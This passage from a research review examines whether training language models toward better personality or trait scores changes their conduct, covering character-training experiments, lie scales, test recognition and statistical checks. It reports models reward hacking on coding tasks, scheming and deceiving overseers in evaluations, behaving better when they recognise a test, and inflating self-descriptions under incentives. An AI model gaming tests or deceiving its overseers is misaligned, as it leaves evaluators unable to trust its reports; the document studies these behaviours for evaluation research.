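A developer who wants better trait scores would train in the opposite direction. Lulla and colleagues also did this, reversing the answers to the same items. The benign models' composite score on the Short Dark Triad was 1.89, compared with a reported 2.73 before training. The 2.73 is probably a mistake, since it matches the earlier Machiavellianism score and the three traits averaged 2.51. The drop would then be about 0.6 points instead of 0.8. Either way, training on benign answers improved the score on items the models had not been trained on.

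The experiment leaves open whether the training also improved the benign models' choices, for example whether a model that learns to describe itself as honest tells fewer lies. Lulla and colleagues plot these models' moral decisions and lies in a supplement, but they don't report the numbers or discuss the results. Their significance tests compared all eight kinds of training and the original models at once, so the dark models alone could account for the significant results.

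Training in this direction may spread less. In the simplified illustration, five honest answers would raise the honest character only from 90 percent to almost 100. The model's assumption about its character changes little, while its questionnaire score can still rise. Prompting seems to show a similar asymmetry. Lulla told USC Dornsife that strongly pro-social prompts don't make models as empathetic as one might think and leave them "kind of neutral." However, the models in the training experiment had room to improve, since before training they lied in about a third of the situations where lying was advantageous.

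### Rewarding good conduct in realistic conversations

In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on its conduct instead of its self-descriptions. They chose 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness, caution about serious risks and corrigibility (staying open to correction and shutdown). A language model wrote difficult conversations in 12 fields such as health, law and engineering, along with criteria for a good response. For example, the model being trained has to correct an unsupported medical claim or plan a risky firmware update in stages.

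These conversations made up 5 percent of the data in a round of reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to give the kinds of responses that were rewarded. A comparison model got the same amount of training without them. On new conversations that tested seven of the traits, the comparison model scored .406 and the trait-trained model .607.

That rise alone would be weak evidence that the disposition changed, because the test conversations resembled the training ones. The researchers also ran 53 other evaluations, covering deception, reward hacking (getting a good score by exploiting flaws in how a task is graded), health advice and more. The trait-trained model did better on 44 of them, 30 of those significantly, and did significantly worse on three. The average gain was 9.1 percentage points.

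To test more strictly whether the effect spreads beyond the training topics, Jagadeesh and colleagues trained another model with trait conversations about health only. It beat the comparison model on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health, 14 of them significantly. On coding tasks that can't be solved without cheating, its score for avoiding reward hacking rose from .136 to .400. They also trained a model on the original conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead of the traits. That model showed no significant gain on any of ten representative evaluations, while the trait reward produced significant gains on seven. Exposure to the conversations was therefore not enough to produce the gains without a reward for the traits.

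#### How much of the gain is refusal or test recognition

The trait-trained model also refused more often on the alignment evaluations, in 23.9 percent of responses compared with 13.2 percent for the comparison model. Refusing can be the right response, but it can also improve a score just by avoiding a bad answer. Jagadeesh and colleagues therefore compared scores on prompts that neither model refused, and the trait-trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations. However, seven of the 20 were the trait tests themselves, where the average gain was about .20 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about .06 on the other 13. Scores were practically unchanged on two of the evaluations most relevant to safety, which measured deception in the model's written reasoning (−.003) and scheming against its overseers (+.002).

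Scores on the trait tests thus rose about three times as much as scores on the other 13 evaluations. Similarly, mathematics gains in Kentucky were about four times as large on the state test as on the national one. The comparison between the trait tests and the other evaluations is loose, because a point on one evaluation may not be worth a point on another, and the other evaluations differ in the behaviors they measure as well as in format. Still, the gap fits a partial change in disposition better than a full one.

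The model could also have learned to recognize evaluations and behave well during them. Sixteen of the 53 evaluations used conversations based on real use of OpenAI's products, which are harder to recognize as tests. The trait-trained model did better on 14 of these 16, but its average gain on them was only 3.6 points, which implies an average gain of about 11.5 points on the other 37. Those 16 evaluations may have covered behaviors that were harder to improve, but Jagadeesh and colleagues don't rule out that awareness of being tested contributed.

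The coding result also depends on how the researchers measured it. In a separate check of whether monitors could catch misbehavior, the two models misbehaved on impossible coding tasks at nearly the same rate (49.7 and 47.3 percent), although rates of scheming and deceptive tool use fell sharply.

#### Persistence, and prediction across models

The change persisted fairly well when the researchers prompted or trained the models to behave badly. When a prompt told the models to act as a careless and misleading medical adviser, the comparison model's average score on five health evaluations fell from .395 to .144, while the trait-trained model's fell from .455 to .336. The trait-trained model also declined less than an earlier model when the researchers trained both to give bad medical advice. But the earlier model had not been through reinforcement learning, so that comparison can't show that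 the traits caused the difference.

Jagadeesh and colleagues also report a rare test of whether a trait score predicts differences between models. Across 13 OpenAI models, scores on the trait conversations had an average rank correlation of .25 with other alignment evaluations, and .84 with DeceptionBench, a test of deception. The .84 is partly luck, because it is the second highest of more than 30 correlations, and models from one company are not independent. But a score based on conduct still seems to predict other conduct better than the self-reports in Contreras's comparison of 25 models, where the average correlation was .09, so it has some validity that training could reduce. The researchers did not test whether the correlations would hold if several developers trained toward the score.

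### Character training that carried over unevenly

In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, to follow a short constitution with five rules: avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, favor America, and prefer six listed cheeses. They included the cheeses because the original model had no such preference, so any change would be easy to see.

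The model first trained on documents that described the rules in various settings, then on example answers that followed them. In a final reinforcement learning stage, another model judged its answers against the constitution. The constitution had three versions. One gave no reason for the rules, one said the model had to follow them because the constitution assigned them, and one derived them from the interests of the United States.

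The models' answers alone would suggest that the training had worked. All three trained versions nearly always chose the listed cheese and the American company, which the original model rarely did. When the researchers asked why, the model trained on assigned rules cited its constitution, and the one trained on American interests talked about American outcomes.

Behavior changed less consistently. The trained models cheated less than the original on School of Reward Hacks, a set of short written tasks whose prompts reveal an exploitable grading method, such as counting the word "grateful" in a thank-you note. They cheated about as often as the original on Impossible-SWEbench, where programming tasks can be passed only by cheating. The constitution's rule against gaming evaluations applied to both tests. In tests where the model acts as an agent and can harm someone to reach a goal, two of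 the three trained versions took harmful actions somewhat more often than the original, and the third did so about as often.

The model lied less on the MASK benchmark after training on the documents and example answers, but its lying returned almost to the original level during the final stage, even though the judge was still rewarding it for following a constitution that told it to be honest. When the researchers later rewarded the models for breaking their rules, the models learned to break them, but some effects of the character training survived in tasks unlike the new training.

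These results come from one small model, with one character-training run per constitution, so small differences between versions may be due to chance. The contrast between preferences and cheating on code is too large to attribute to chance. The model had learned what its constitution said about gaming evaluations and acted on it in short written exchanges, but not when it worked through a programming task.

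### When questionnaire answers change and ordinary replies do not

Song and colleagues compared models' questionnaire answers with what the models tend to write to users. They used 104 real questions, each with five possible replies. In earlier work, 681 people had filled in questionnaires and rated how closely each reply matched their own thinking. Their responses showed which values and traits each reply expressed. Song and colleagues then built a second profile of each model from the probability that it would write each reply, without asking it to describe itself.

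Across eight open models, two questionnaires about values ranked the values similarly, with an average rank correlation of .74, but the profile from the longer questionnaire correlated only .31 with the profile from the models' replies. For the Big Five, the corresponding correlations were .77 and .26.

The researchers then told models to answer as members of eight groups, such as people over 80 or people on the political right, and compared the resulting shifts in ten values with real differences in a European survey. The questionnaire answers matched the direction of the human differences in 62 of the 80 shifts, while the replies matched it in 40, the number expected by chance. Han and colleagues had found the same split between self-description and behavior when they tested the agreeable persona.

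Persona prompts don't train the model, so the more relevant evidence comes from four models that Song and colleagues compared before and after instruction tuning. Questionnaire scores for benevolent values rose in 11 of 12 comparisons. In the models' replies, the same values rose in seven and fell in five. Tuning changed the replies in similar ways across models, so the differences were not just noise, but it changed different values in the replies than on the questionnaire.

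Item recognition probably explains part of this. Song and colleagues rewrote the questionnaire items to make their purpose less obvious, for example by replacing "is talkative" with a description of someone who keeps a conversation going. Tuning made answers to the original value items depend much more on which value an item measured, but this increase disappeared on the rewritten items. All four pairs of models showed this pattern, which is suggestive, but four pairs are too few for statistical significance. We would expect the same pattern if tuning mainly taught the models which values to endorse when those values are named.

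The measure of replies is limited too, because it covers only five prepared replies to each question and can miss tendencies that would appear if the model wrote freely.

### When conduct changes and trait scores barely move

Training can also change a model without moving its trait score. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied the text about AI in their pretraining data. About 1 percent of one model's data consisted of synthetic documents, such as news articles and research papers, in which an AI faces a high-stakes decision and acts well.

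The researchers tested the models on questions that offer an AI a good action and a tempting bad one, such as deceiving its developers to keep its own goals. On 2,671 questions, the model without the extra documents chose the bad action 45 percent of the time, and the model with them chose it 9 percent of the time. The researchers had based the documents on these questions, but the rate also fell from 40 to 6 percent on another 1,503 questions for which they generated no documents.

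They also gave the models TRAIT, the scenario test that Lee and colleagues built. The Big Five scores hardly differed between models. Machiavellianism and psychopathy were lower in the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI, but further training as assistants removed most of these differences. The difference in safety choices remained. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the assistant trained without the extra documents chose the bad action 34 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the assistant trained on them. An evaluator who relied on TRAIT would have seen little difference between these two assistants.

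The gap also persisted when the researchers trained the assistants on nearly two million more conversations about programming and multiple-choice questions. Tice and colleagues found that fictional stories about kind and loyal AI companions worked much less well than documents about the specific dilemmas. The training may therefore have taught a fairly narrow disposition to behave well as an AI in high-stakes situations that general personality traits don't capture. The small models only chose between two described actions, so it is unclear whether they would take the actions they chose.

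Self-reports can match behavior more closely when the question is more direct. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) found that models rated themselves as more harmful after narrow training made them misaligned, and as less harmful again after corrective training. This is good evidence that self-ratings can reflect a large change in one model's behavior, but it applies to models whose developers trained the behavior and not the self-ratings. If developers trained the self-ratings directly, the ratings could stop matching the behavior.

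### How far the tests were from the training

The studies' findings conflict less than their main results suggest, because researchers trained models on different things and used tests that varied in how closely they resembled the training. The table shows what changed in each study and where the effect was missing or unclear.

| Study | What the training contained | What changed | What did not clearly change |
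|---|---|---|---|
| Lulla and colleagues | Self-descriptions | A new questionnaire; moral choices and lies in the dark versions | Choices of the benign versions (no figures) |
| Jagadeesh and colleagues | Graded conduct in varied conversations | 44 of 53 other evaluations | Scheming and deception in reasoning, once refusals are excluded |
| Khursheed and colleagues | Documents about rules, and answers judged against them | Stated preferences; cheating on short written tasks | Cheating on a coding benchmark; harmful actions as an agent |
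| Song and colleagues | General instruction tuning | Benevolent values on questionnaires | The same values in replies to users |
| Tice and colleagues | Documents about AI conduct | Choices in safety dilemmas | Big Five scores |

Training on conduct in varied, realistic conversations seems most promising. It is closer to the beneficial washback that language teachers hope for, because practicing for the test is much the same as practicing the behavior. It also gives the model no questionnaire format to recognize, so a character that is honest only on tests is harder to learn. But no one has trained one copy of a model on benign self-descriptions and another on good conduct, then given both the same tests. The advantage of training on conduct is therefore an inference from experiments that also differ in model, amount of data and choice of traits.

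The two experiments that rewarded conduct had different results on programming. After training on health conversations alone, OpenAI's model cheated less on impossible coding tasks by one measure, while character training made no difference to gpt-oss-20b on a similar benchmark. OpenAI's training covered fifteen traits in up to twelve fields, while the constitution used for gpt-oss-20b had five rules, two of them about cheese and America. OpenAI's model may also have been more capable already. Either difference could explain why the training carried over to code in only one model.

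The tests also differ in how independent they are of the training. Lulla and colleagues used questionnaires and dilemmas that other psychologists had published years earlier, although the test of lying covered some of the same subjects as the training items. OpenAI wrote the training criteria, the trait test and many of the 53 evaluations, so training on a mistaken idea of good conduct could still raise scores on the tests it wrote. The trait-trained model also generally did better on benchmarks from outside researchers. In the gpt-oss-20b study, Claude models generated training data, judged the answers during training and scored most of the tests. Khursheed and colleagues repeated the main scoring with other models as judges and got similar results, which makes a shared bias less likely but doesn't rule out one common to all the judges.

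## Lie scales and impression-management checks on model scores

When training raises a model's trait score, an evaluator would like an easy way to tell whether the new answers are believable. Clinical psychologists have long built checks for this into their questionnaires, and researchers have begun to apply them to language models. But these checks depend on assumptions about what is normal for a person.

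### How the checks work in people

The best-known checks are in the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a clinical questionnaire. Its second edition, the MMPI-2, has 567 statements that respondents mark as true or false. The L scale (for "lie") consists of 15 items about petty faults that nearly everyone has, such as getting angry now and then. Respondents get a point for each fault they deny by answering "false". The K scale measures defensiveness more subtly with 30 items, and "false" adds a point on all but one. Clinicians convert the points to T-scores, which have an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10 in the comparison group.

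Two further scales check whether a person's answers are consistent, which the examiner can do without knowing whether they are true. The True Response Inconsistency scale (TRIN) counts pairs of opposite statements that got the same answer, such as "true" for both "I sleep well" and "I often lie awake at night". This reveals a habit of agreeing or disagreeing with everything. Speed (2023), in *Assessing the nature of large language models*, gives 80 as the TRIN score above which a profile is invalid. The Variable Response Inconsistency scale (VRIN) counts contradictions between related items more generally, and a high score suggests random or careless answers.

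Douglas Crowne and David Marlowe published a lie scale for general use in 1960. Earlier scales raised a person's score for denying psychiatric symptoms, so a healthy person could look like someone trying to make a good impression. The 33 items of the Marlowe-Crowne scale instead cover everyday conduct, such as "I have never intensely disliked anyone."

Delroy Paulhus later distinguished two reasons people give flattering answers. A person who claims "I have never dropped litter on the street" probably knows this is false, and Paulhus called this impression management. A person who agrees that "My first impressions of people usually turn out to be right" may sincerely believe it, which he called self-deception. His questionnaire, the Balanced Inventory of Desirable Responding, scores the two separately.

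### Whether correcting for a lie scale improves prediction

In clinical, forensic and hiring assessments, examiners read these scales first. If the scores are too high, they treat the rest of the profile as uninterpretable, as Cacioli (2026), in *Before You Interpret the Profile*, explains. A milder approach is to keep the profile but remove the part of each trait score that the lie scale can account for. If X is the trait score, S the lie score and Y the person's conduct, the corrected score correlates with conduct at

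r′ = (r(X,Y) − r(X,S) × r(S,Y)) / √(1 − r(X,S)²).

Suppose the trait score correlates .20 with job performance and .30 with the lie score, and the lie score is unrelated to performance. Correcting the trait score for the lie score then raises its correlation with performance only from .20 to .21. If the lie score instead correlates .10 with performance, the correction lowers the trait score's validity to .18.

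These small changes fit the finding by Ones, Viswesvaran and Reiss that such corrections leave validity in hiring unchanged. They also concluded that desirability scales partly measure real differences in emotional stability and conscientiousness. Someone who claims to keep every promise may be unusually reliable, and a correction would lower that person's score for saying so.

Many applicants do fake, so this finding mainly counts against using lie scales to identify them or correct their scores. Some evidence supports the scales. Cacioli cites research on forensic assessment in which coaching systematically raised scores on the scales that detect excessive virtue, and compares this coaching to training a model on human feedback.

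### Better answers when the test is recognizable

Language models also describe themselves more favorably when a conversation contains more signs that it is a personality test. In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) gave a 100-item Big Five questionnaire to eight models, all now old. They split the questionnaire into batches, started a new conversation for each one, and varied the batch size.

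GPT-4 averaged 3.64 out of 5 for agreeableness and 2.87 for neuroticism when it answered one item at a time, and 4.41 and 2.02 when it answered 20 at a time. Its scores on the five traits moved in the desirable direction by an average of 1.20 human standard deviations, more than people's scores moved on any trait when experimenters told them to fake their answers.

GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 could identify a personality survey from five randomly chosen items more than 90 percent of the time. When a prompt told GPT-4 that it was taking such a survey, its scores shifted about as much with one item in the prompt as with five. This is good evidence that recognition matters, because a single item leaves no others to influence the answer. But recognition doesn't fully determine how far the scores move. GPT-3.5 identified the survey less often than PaLM 2 (45 percent compared with 55), yet its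 scores shifted more.

Paraphrasing the items made little difference, so the models were not just repeating memorized answers. Agreement bias can't explain the whole shift in GPT-4's scores, because about half of it remained when every item was reworded in reverse.

The one-item answers were all fairly close to the midpoint of the scale, which may mean only that the model was noncommittal, so they aren't necessarily the honest ones. The experiment does show that a model's trait score depends on how many items the evaluator shows at once. Two laboratories could therefore give the same model the same questionnaire and report profiles more than a standard deviation apart.

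### What models score on lie scales

In June 2023, Speed gave the MMPI-2 to GPT-3.5 after asking it to pretend that it was not an AI model. GPT-3.5 answered "true" to 77 percent of the items, and its TRIN score was 120. Its T-scores were 35 on L and 30 on K, the lowest possible on both. In a person, an L score this low would suggest unusual frankness about small faults, but a model that tends to agree will also get low scores on L and K because both scales give points for "false".

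GPT-3.5 also took Paulhus's questionnaire several times that summer. Half of its items are reverse-keyed, so a habit of agreeing has less effect on the scores. The model scored high on impression management compared with the average man, and low on self-deception. It therefore looked eager to impress, though another lie scale had made it look very frank.

*MindShift* (Vasiliuk, Abdullaeva and colleagues, 2025) used the MMPI-2 on a much larger scale, with 41 models that each played 100 briefly described characters. It excluded Falcon 7B Instruct because the model answered "true" 96 percent of the time. The model's L score was among the lowest of all the models, as one would expect from the scoring.

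The consistency scales worked well. Models with a VRIN score below 80 had good internal consistency on the test's other scales, while the results of models above 80 were untrustworthy. VRIN and TRIN carry over to models more easily than L because whether two answers contradict each other doesn't depend on who gives them.

The L scores themselves are harder to interpret. Vasiliuk and colleagues calculated T-scores by comparing models with each other because models and people had such different averages. An L score of 60 therefore means that a model denies more faults than the average model, but not necessarily more than a person would.

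Their results allow a rough comparison of models before and after instruction tuning. Excluding Falcon, L rose by 3 to 16 points in six of eight pairs and fell by 7 and 9 points in the other two. Tuning may make models describe themselves as more virtuous, but it could also make them less likely to answer "true", which would also raise L.

The one hint that a validity scale is related to something outside the questionnaire comes from the Mistral family, where models with higher K scores did worse on TruthfulQA, a test of common false beliefs (r = −.89). But Vasiliuk and colleagues examined many such correlations, and models from one family are not independent, so the link needs to be tested on new models.

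The largest recent set of profiles also includes a lie scale. In *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?*, Fedorinina, Fattakhova and colleagues (2026) gave 22 models 11 questionnaires in Russian, including the Eysenck Personality Inventory, which has nine lie items. Eighteen models had elevated lie scores, all except GPT-5.5, Kimi-K2.5 and two open models from OpenAI. By clinical standards, an elevated lie score would cast doubt on the rest of a model's profile. Fedorinina and colleagues instead treat the elevated scores as a side effect of training models to be safe and prosocial, and go on to interpret the profiles.

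A general tendency to give flattering answers doesn't explain these results very well, and the models may have answered the lie items on some other basis. Nearly all of them scored high on neuroticism on the same questionnaire, whereas a person trying to impress an examiner would normally deny being anxious. The prompts also contained the full text of each questionnaire, and Salecha and colleagues had found that models give more flattering answers when shown more items at once.

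### When an improbable virtue is literally true

One of Eysenck's lie items asks whether the respondent has ever been late for an appointment or for work. Almost everyone has, so "no" counts toward the lie score. A language model has no appointments, so its "no" is true but still counts. The same applies when it says that it has never dropped litter or, on a literal reading, that it never loses its temper.

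A lie item is useful only if honest and dishonest respondents answer it differently. Suppose 20 percent of job applicants are faking, and that 60 percent of fakers claim an improbable virtue, compared with 5 percent of honest applicants. Out of 100 applicants, 12 fakers and four honest people make the claim, so an applicant who makes it has a 75 percent chance of being a faker. If 20 percent of models give misleading answers but the claim is literally true of every model, then honest and misleading models all make it, and the chance that a model making it is misleading stays at 20 percent.

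Other items on the same scale do apply to models, such as whether the respondent sometimes talks about things they know nothing about. Models sometimes make up facts, so a model that answers "no" is claiming a virtue it lacks. A total lie score adds this false claim to the harmless one about appointments, so two models with the same total could differ greatly in how honestly they answered.

It also isn't always clear who the answers describe. Speed's prompt asked GPT-3.5 to pretend to be human, and Vasiliuk and colleagues assigned characters. When Fedorinina and colleagues asked models to explain their answers, many wrote that they had simulated a hypothetical, emotionally balanced person. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote that it had no real self to base a preference on and wasn't allowed to lie, so it always chose "1". These explanations may not reflect how the models chose, but if they do, a lie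 scale measures the imagined person's virtue rather than the model's honesty.

In the earlier worked example, uneven inflation cut the correlation between score and conduct from .41 to .27. The table extends that example, showing the correlation after an evaluator corrects the trait score by removing everything in it that a lie scale can predict.

| What differences in lie scores reflect | r between corrected score and conduct |
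|---|---|
| Inflation only | .41 |
| Inflation and the trait itself, added together | 0 |
| Nothing, because all models get the same lie score | .27 |

Correcting trait scores with a lie scale would restore all of the lost validity if the scale measured only inflation. If honest models also score high on the lie scale because their claims are true, the correction removes the trait along with the inflation and leaves only response bias and noise. If every model truthfully denies faults such as being late, the lie scores don't differ and the correction has no effect.

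Developers can produce the third result on purpose. Lie items have been in print for decades, so a developer can train a model on them as easily as on trait items. To get a low lie score, the model would have to admit to small human faults, so it might learn to say that it sometimes loses its temper or was once late for work. These statements would make it look more candid, but they are false, so training toward a low lie score could reward a minor form of the dishonesty that the scale is supposed to detect.

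An evaluator could write new lie-scale items about faults that models really have, such as confidently stating false information. A model can truthfully deny many human faults, but the evaluator would know that a denial of these was false. The new items would work only until developers trained on them too, because a model can learn to admit that it makes mistakes in general and still conceal a particular mistake from a user.

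### Checking claims against known answers

A stronger check compares a model's claims with something the evaluator can verify. Speed tried a simple version, the Over-Claiming Questionnaire, which mixes real terms with invented ones, such as "choraline", and asks which are familiar. People who want to seem knowledgeable often claim to recognize the invented terms. GPT-3.5 got a perfect score twice, so Speed dropped the test. These scores are more informative than a low score on L, because the invented terms are fake whether a person or a model answers.

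Cacioli applied a similar idea to models' confidence. Twenty models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, answered 524 items. After most answers, they chose whether to keep or withdraw the answer and whether to bet that it was correct. Cacioli named the resulting measures after clinical validity scales, but they contain no claims about virtue. "L" is the share of wrong answers that a model keeps, and "K" is the share of wrong answers that it bets on.

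Cacioli classified a model as invalid if, for example, its L was at least .95, or if it withdrew correct answers more often than wrong ones. Four models failed: DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen 80B Think and Gemma 1B. Among the other 16, the decision to keep an answer had an average correlation of .18 with whether it was correct. The correlation was close to zero in three of the failed models and −.80 in DeepSeek-R1, so the answers DeepSeek-R1 withdrew were usually correct.

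Passing this check doesn't prove that a model's confidence is informative. When Cacioli ran it on simulated response patterns, one that randomly kept 80 percent of its answers passed. On some items, models also had to choose, before answering, whether to answer directly, request a hint or decline. For 12 of the 20 models, these choices led to a different assessment of validity than the judgments they made after answering.

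The method needs an answer key. Extending it to traits would require records of how the model behaves, which the trait questionnaire was supposed to make unnecessary. Blandfort and Pawar had such records, so they could show without a lie scale that models understate their own harmful behavior.

### Comparing answers under different incentives

Another approach is to give a model the same test under different conditions and see how far its answers move. Popa, Cola and colleagues (2026), in *Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs*, did this with seven models and about 1,000 TRAIT scenarios for each Dark Triad trait. The baseline prompt promised that the answers were private and that nobody would judge them. The other prompts described a situation without saying how to respond:

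- **Reasons to look good:** The model was applying for a job at a psychological treatment center, or a court was considering its release from custody.
- **Reasons to look bad:** The model was applying for a leadership position that required decisions harmful to employees, or facing a court that might choose treatment over punishment if it seemed impaired.

In the treatment-center version, all seven models lowered their psychopathy scores, and most lowered their Machiavellianism and narcissism scores. The custody hearing had a weaker effect, and two models' psychopathy scores rose slightly. When the models had a reason to look bad, most scored higher on Machiavellianism and narcissism when applying for the leadership job, but the results in court were mixed. When Popa and colleagues explicitly told the models to seem ruthless to get the leadership job, most models' scores on these two traits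 rose by more than 70 percentage points.

The last result mostly shows that the models follow instructions. The smaller shifts are more relevant because the models had to infer what was wanted. Even these shifts aren't necessarily faking, because TRAIT asks what to do in a situation, and someone hired to care for patients may have good reason to choose more caring responses. Popa and colleagues did not include a lie scale, so their study can't show whether one would have detected the shifts.

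They also report an index of how one-sided the changes were, which can look dramatic when few answers changed. If *u* answers move toward the dark trait and *d* move away from it, the index works out to

(u − d) / (u + d + 1).

Suppose three of 1,000 answers change, all away from the trait. The index is −.75, although the score falls by only 0.3 percentage points. If 60 answers move away from the trait and 20 toward it, the score falls by 4 percentage points, but the index is only −.49.

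Okada and colleagues measured how far explicit instructions to make a good impression moved each trait score. They divided the average shift by the standard deviation of the shifts across the 50 characters that each model played. On ordinary rating scales, all 45 shifts, one for each of five traits in nine models, were significant and in the desirable direction.

This measure depends on how uniform the shifts are as well as how large, so a large value doesn't always mean that the scores moved far. For example, the result is 2 if three characters' scores rise by .1, .2 and .3 points, and 5 if they rise by .8, 1.0 and 1.2 points.

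If a model scores differently when told to answer honestly than when told to look good, its score can be faked. If the scores match, the model might be resisting the instruction to look good, or it might already give the most flattering answers when told to be honest. A developer who trained a model to give ideal answers under every prompt would eliminate the difference without making the model any more honest. An evaluator can partly guard against this by checking whether the scores under the honest instruction are already near the top of the scale.

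### Choosing between equally attractive statements

Forced-choice questions are meant to prevent flattering answers rather than detect them. The questionnaire that Okada and colleagues built pairs statements with similar desirability ratings. One pair is "Respect others" and "Remain calm under pressure", both rated 9, the maximum. Another is "Cut others to pieces" and "Dislike myself", both rated close to 1.

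With these pairs, only four of the 45 shifts were still significant. The other 41 may not have been zero, because with 50 characters and a correction for multiple tests, a shift had to be about half the standard deviation of the shifts to count as significant. Some models still had shifts that Okada and colleagues considered too large to ignore.

Under honest instructions, the forced-choice format usually recovered the assigned personalities less accurately than rating scales did. Accuracy here is the correlation between the assigned trait levels and the levels estimated from the answers. Most of the forced-choice correlations stayed at or above .50, the minimum that Okada and colleagues consider acceptable. But at .50, the estimates share only a quarter of their variance with the assigned traits, compared with about half at .70. Part of the loss may come from having less data, since the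 same 60 statements yield 60 ratings but only 30 choices.

Okada and colleagues recommend rating scales when nothing encourages the model to look good, because they recover a prompted personality better than forced choice does under those conditions. They consider forced choice safer for audits, where looking good is rewarded.

The statements were matched on how desirable two models judged them to be for an adult person, which is a weakness when the respondent is an AI assistant. The models' ratings of a sample of trait words agreed closely with human ratings (r = .95), so their judgments probably reflect what people admire in other people. But "Am concerned about others" and "Carry out my plans" are paired because both were rated 8.87, and someone evaluating an AI system for safety would probably find the first more reassuring, since a model determined to carry out its plans could be dangerous.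 A model trying to look safe would therefore still have an obvious best answer. Researchers could reduce the problem by asking how desirable each statement is for an assistant and matching the pairs again.

Even well-matched pairs may not make the scores predict conduct better. Huber and colleagues found no such improvement among the online workers they tested, and no one has yet checked for it with the questionnaire by Okada and colleagues.

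## How a loss of predictive validity can be detected

To find out whether a trait score has lost predictive validity, an evaluator has to compare a model's answers with its conduct twice, once before developers start optimizing for the score and once afterward. Lie scales and matched statements are not enough because they involve only the answers.

### The same correlation, before and after

The most direct evidence that a score has lost predictive validity would be a drop in its correlation with conduct. For a fair comparison, the evaluator needs the same questionnaire, the same test of conduct and comparable models each time the correlation is measured.

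No one seems to have published a study comparing how well a language model's trait scores predict its behavior before and after developers optimize for them. Researchers who trained models on traits measured how much scores and behavior changed, but not whether the scores became worse predictors. Researchers who measured how well scores predict behavior did so only once, in finished models.

The closest evidence comes from Song and colleagues, who compared four models before and after instruction tuning. They correlated each model's questionnaire profile with the profile from its replies to users. For the Big Five, the average rank correlation fell from .525 to .275, dropping in two models and staying the same in the other two. For values, it barely changed, from .318 to .339. A loss of predictive validity could produce the drop seen for traits, but the developers had tuned these models for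 general use, not toward the questionnaire. The correlation is also based on only five traits, so a change in one can shift it a lot. If one trait moves from the top of the ranking to the bottom, the correlation between the old and new rankings falls from 1 to 0.

A before-and-after study also has to allow for noise in the measure of conduct. Suppose the score would correlate .40 with a perfectly measured criterion both before and after training. If noise reduces the correlation to 90% of its true size before training, the evaluator will observe .36. Training may then make misconduct so rare that the remaining differences are mostly chance. If noise now reduces the correlation to 60% of its true size, the evaluator will observe .24, a drop of one third, even though the score's validity has not changed.

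Blandfort and Pawar estimated this limit for every model and test, and dropped cases where behavior was too noisy or too constant to predict. This excluded several of the most capable models from the agent tests. They also fixed their main claims before scoring the final test data, and three of the expected results did not hold up. Researchers testing for a loss of predictive validity also need to fix their claims in advance, because with several traits and several tests of conduct they can nearly always find one correlation that fell.

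### Choosing the conduct to predict

A trait score can also seem to lose predictive validity because the evaluator has changed the criterion. The trait score that Jagadeesh and colleagues built correlated .84 with one test of deception, but only .25 on average with other alignment evaluations (tests of whether a model behaves as its developers intend). An evaluator who validated the score on the deception test and later checked it against a typical alignment evaluation would find a much lower correlation, even if nobody had optimized for the score.

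Scores on different alignment evaluations correlate only weakly. Jagadeesh and colleagues compared 33 evaluations across 13 models and found an average rank correlation of .107 between pairs. Shuffling the scores at random gave averages between −.019 and .029, so the evaluations do share something, but part of it is general ability. The average fell to .063 after the researchers removed what scores in science, mathematics and programming could explain. Two sycophancy tests correlated strongly, but two tests of reward hacking, EvilGenie and School of Reward Hacks, did not.

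This limits how well any general trait score can do. As a simplification, suppose that the evaluations share a single tendency and all reflect it equally. A perfect measure of that tendency would then correlate √.107, or about .33, with any one evaluation. Seen against that limit, the .25 looks respectable. The average of k evaluations reflects the shared tendency much better, with a reliability of

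k × .107 / [1 + (k − 1) × .107].

For all 33 this comes to .80, and the perfect measure would correlate √.80, or .89, with their average.

To find out whether a general trait score has lost predictive validity, an evaluator should therefore compare it with an average of many evaluations. A good average can still hide a serious fault, because a model that rarely flatters anyone may cheat on programming tasks. Checking for a particular danger takes several tests of that danger, because tests with the same label can measure different things, as the two reward-hacking tests do. All 13 models came from one company, so the correlations could be quite different across the whole market.

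### Why released models are weak evidence

The least expensive study would compare commercial models released before developers cared about trait scores with those released later. A drop in the correlation between scores and conduct from .40 in the earlier group to .17 in the later one would suggest that the scores had lost predictive validity, but detecting a difference of that size would take far too many models.

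The calculation starts by converting each correlation to

z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)],

because the sampling error of z is about 1/√(n − 3) whatever the size of r. Here .40 becomes .424 and .17 becomes .172, a difference of .252. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting it at the usual 5 percent significance level, a researcher needs

n = 3 + 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / .252² ≈ 250

independent models in each generation. With 40 in each, the standard error of the difference is √(2/37), or .23. The expected drop is then only about one standard error, and the study would detect it about one time in five. Even the 244 models that Zierahn and colleagues compared would be too few, and many of those were related.

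Testing the same models before and after developers optimize for the scores would help, because an unusual sample affects both correlations. In the worked example, uneven inflation cut the correlation from .41 to .27. Detecting that drop takes about 620 models in each of two separate groups. If the models' conduct stays the same, testing about 310 models twice is enough, but even 310 is more than anyone has tested.

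Even a large sample wouldn't establish why a score lost predictive validity. Developers change the training data, model size and safety training all at once between generations of models. The spread of scores may also narrow, which by itself lowers a correlation. Developers rarely disclose whether they trained toward a trait score, so researchers can't tell which ones did.

### Training copies of one model by different amounts

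A researcher can avoid most of these problems by creating the pressure deliberately. The researcher trains several copies of one open model toward a better trait score, each for a different length of time, and then measures each copy's score on the training items, its score on parallel items left out of training, and its conduct. The table uses invented numbers to show what the results might look like for a ten-item honesty scale, where conduct is how often the model admits that it failed at a task.

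| Training steps | Score on trained items | Score on unseen items | Failures admitted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34 | 34 | 70 |
| 100 | 40 | 38 | 74 |
| 200 | 45 | 42 | 76 |
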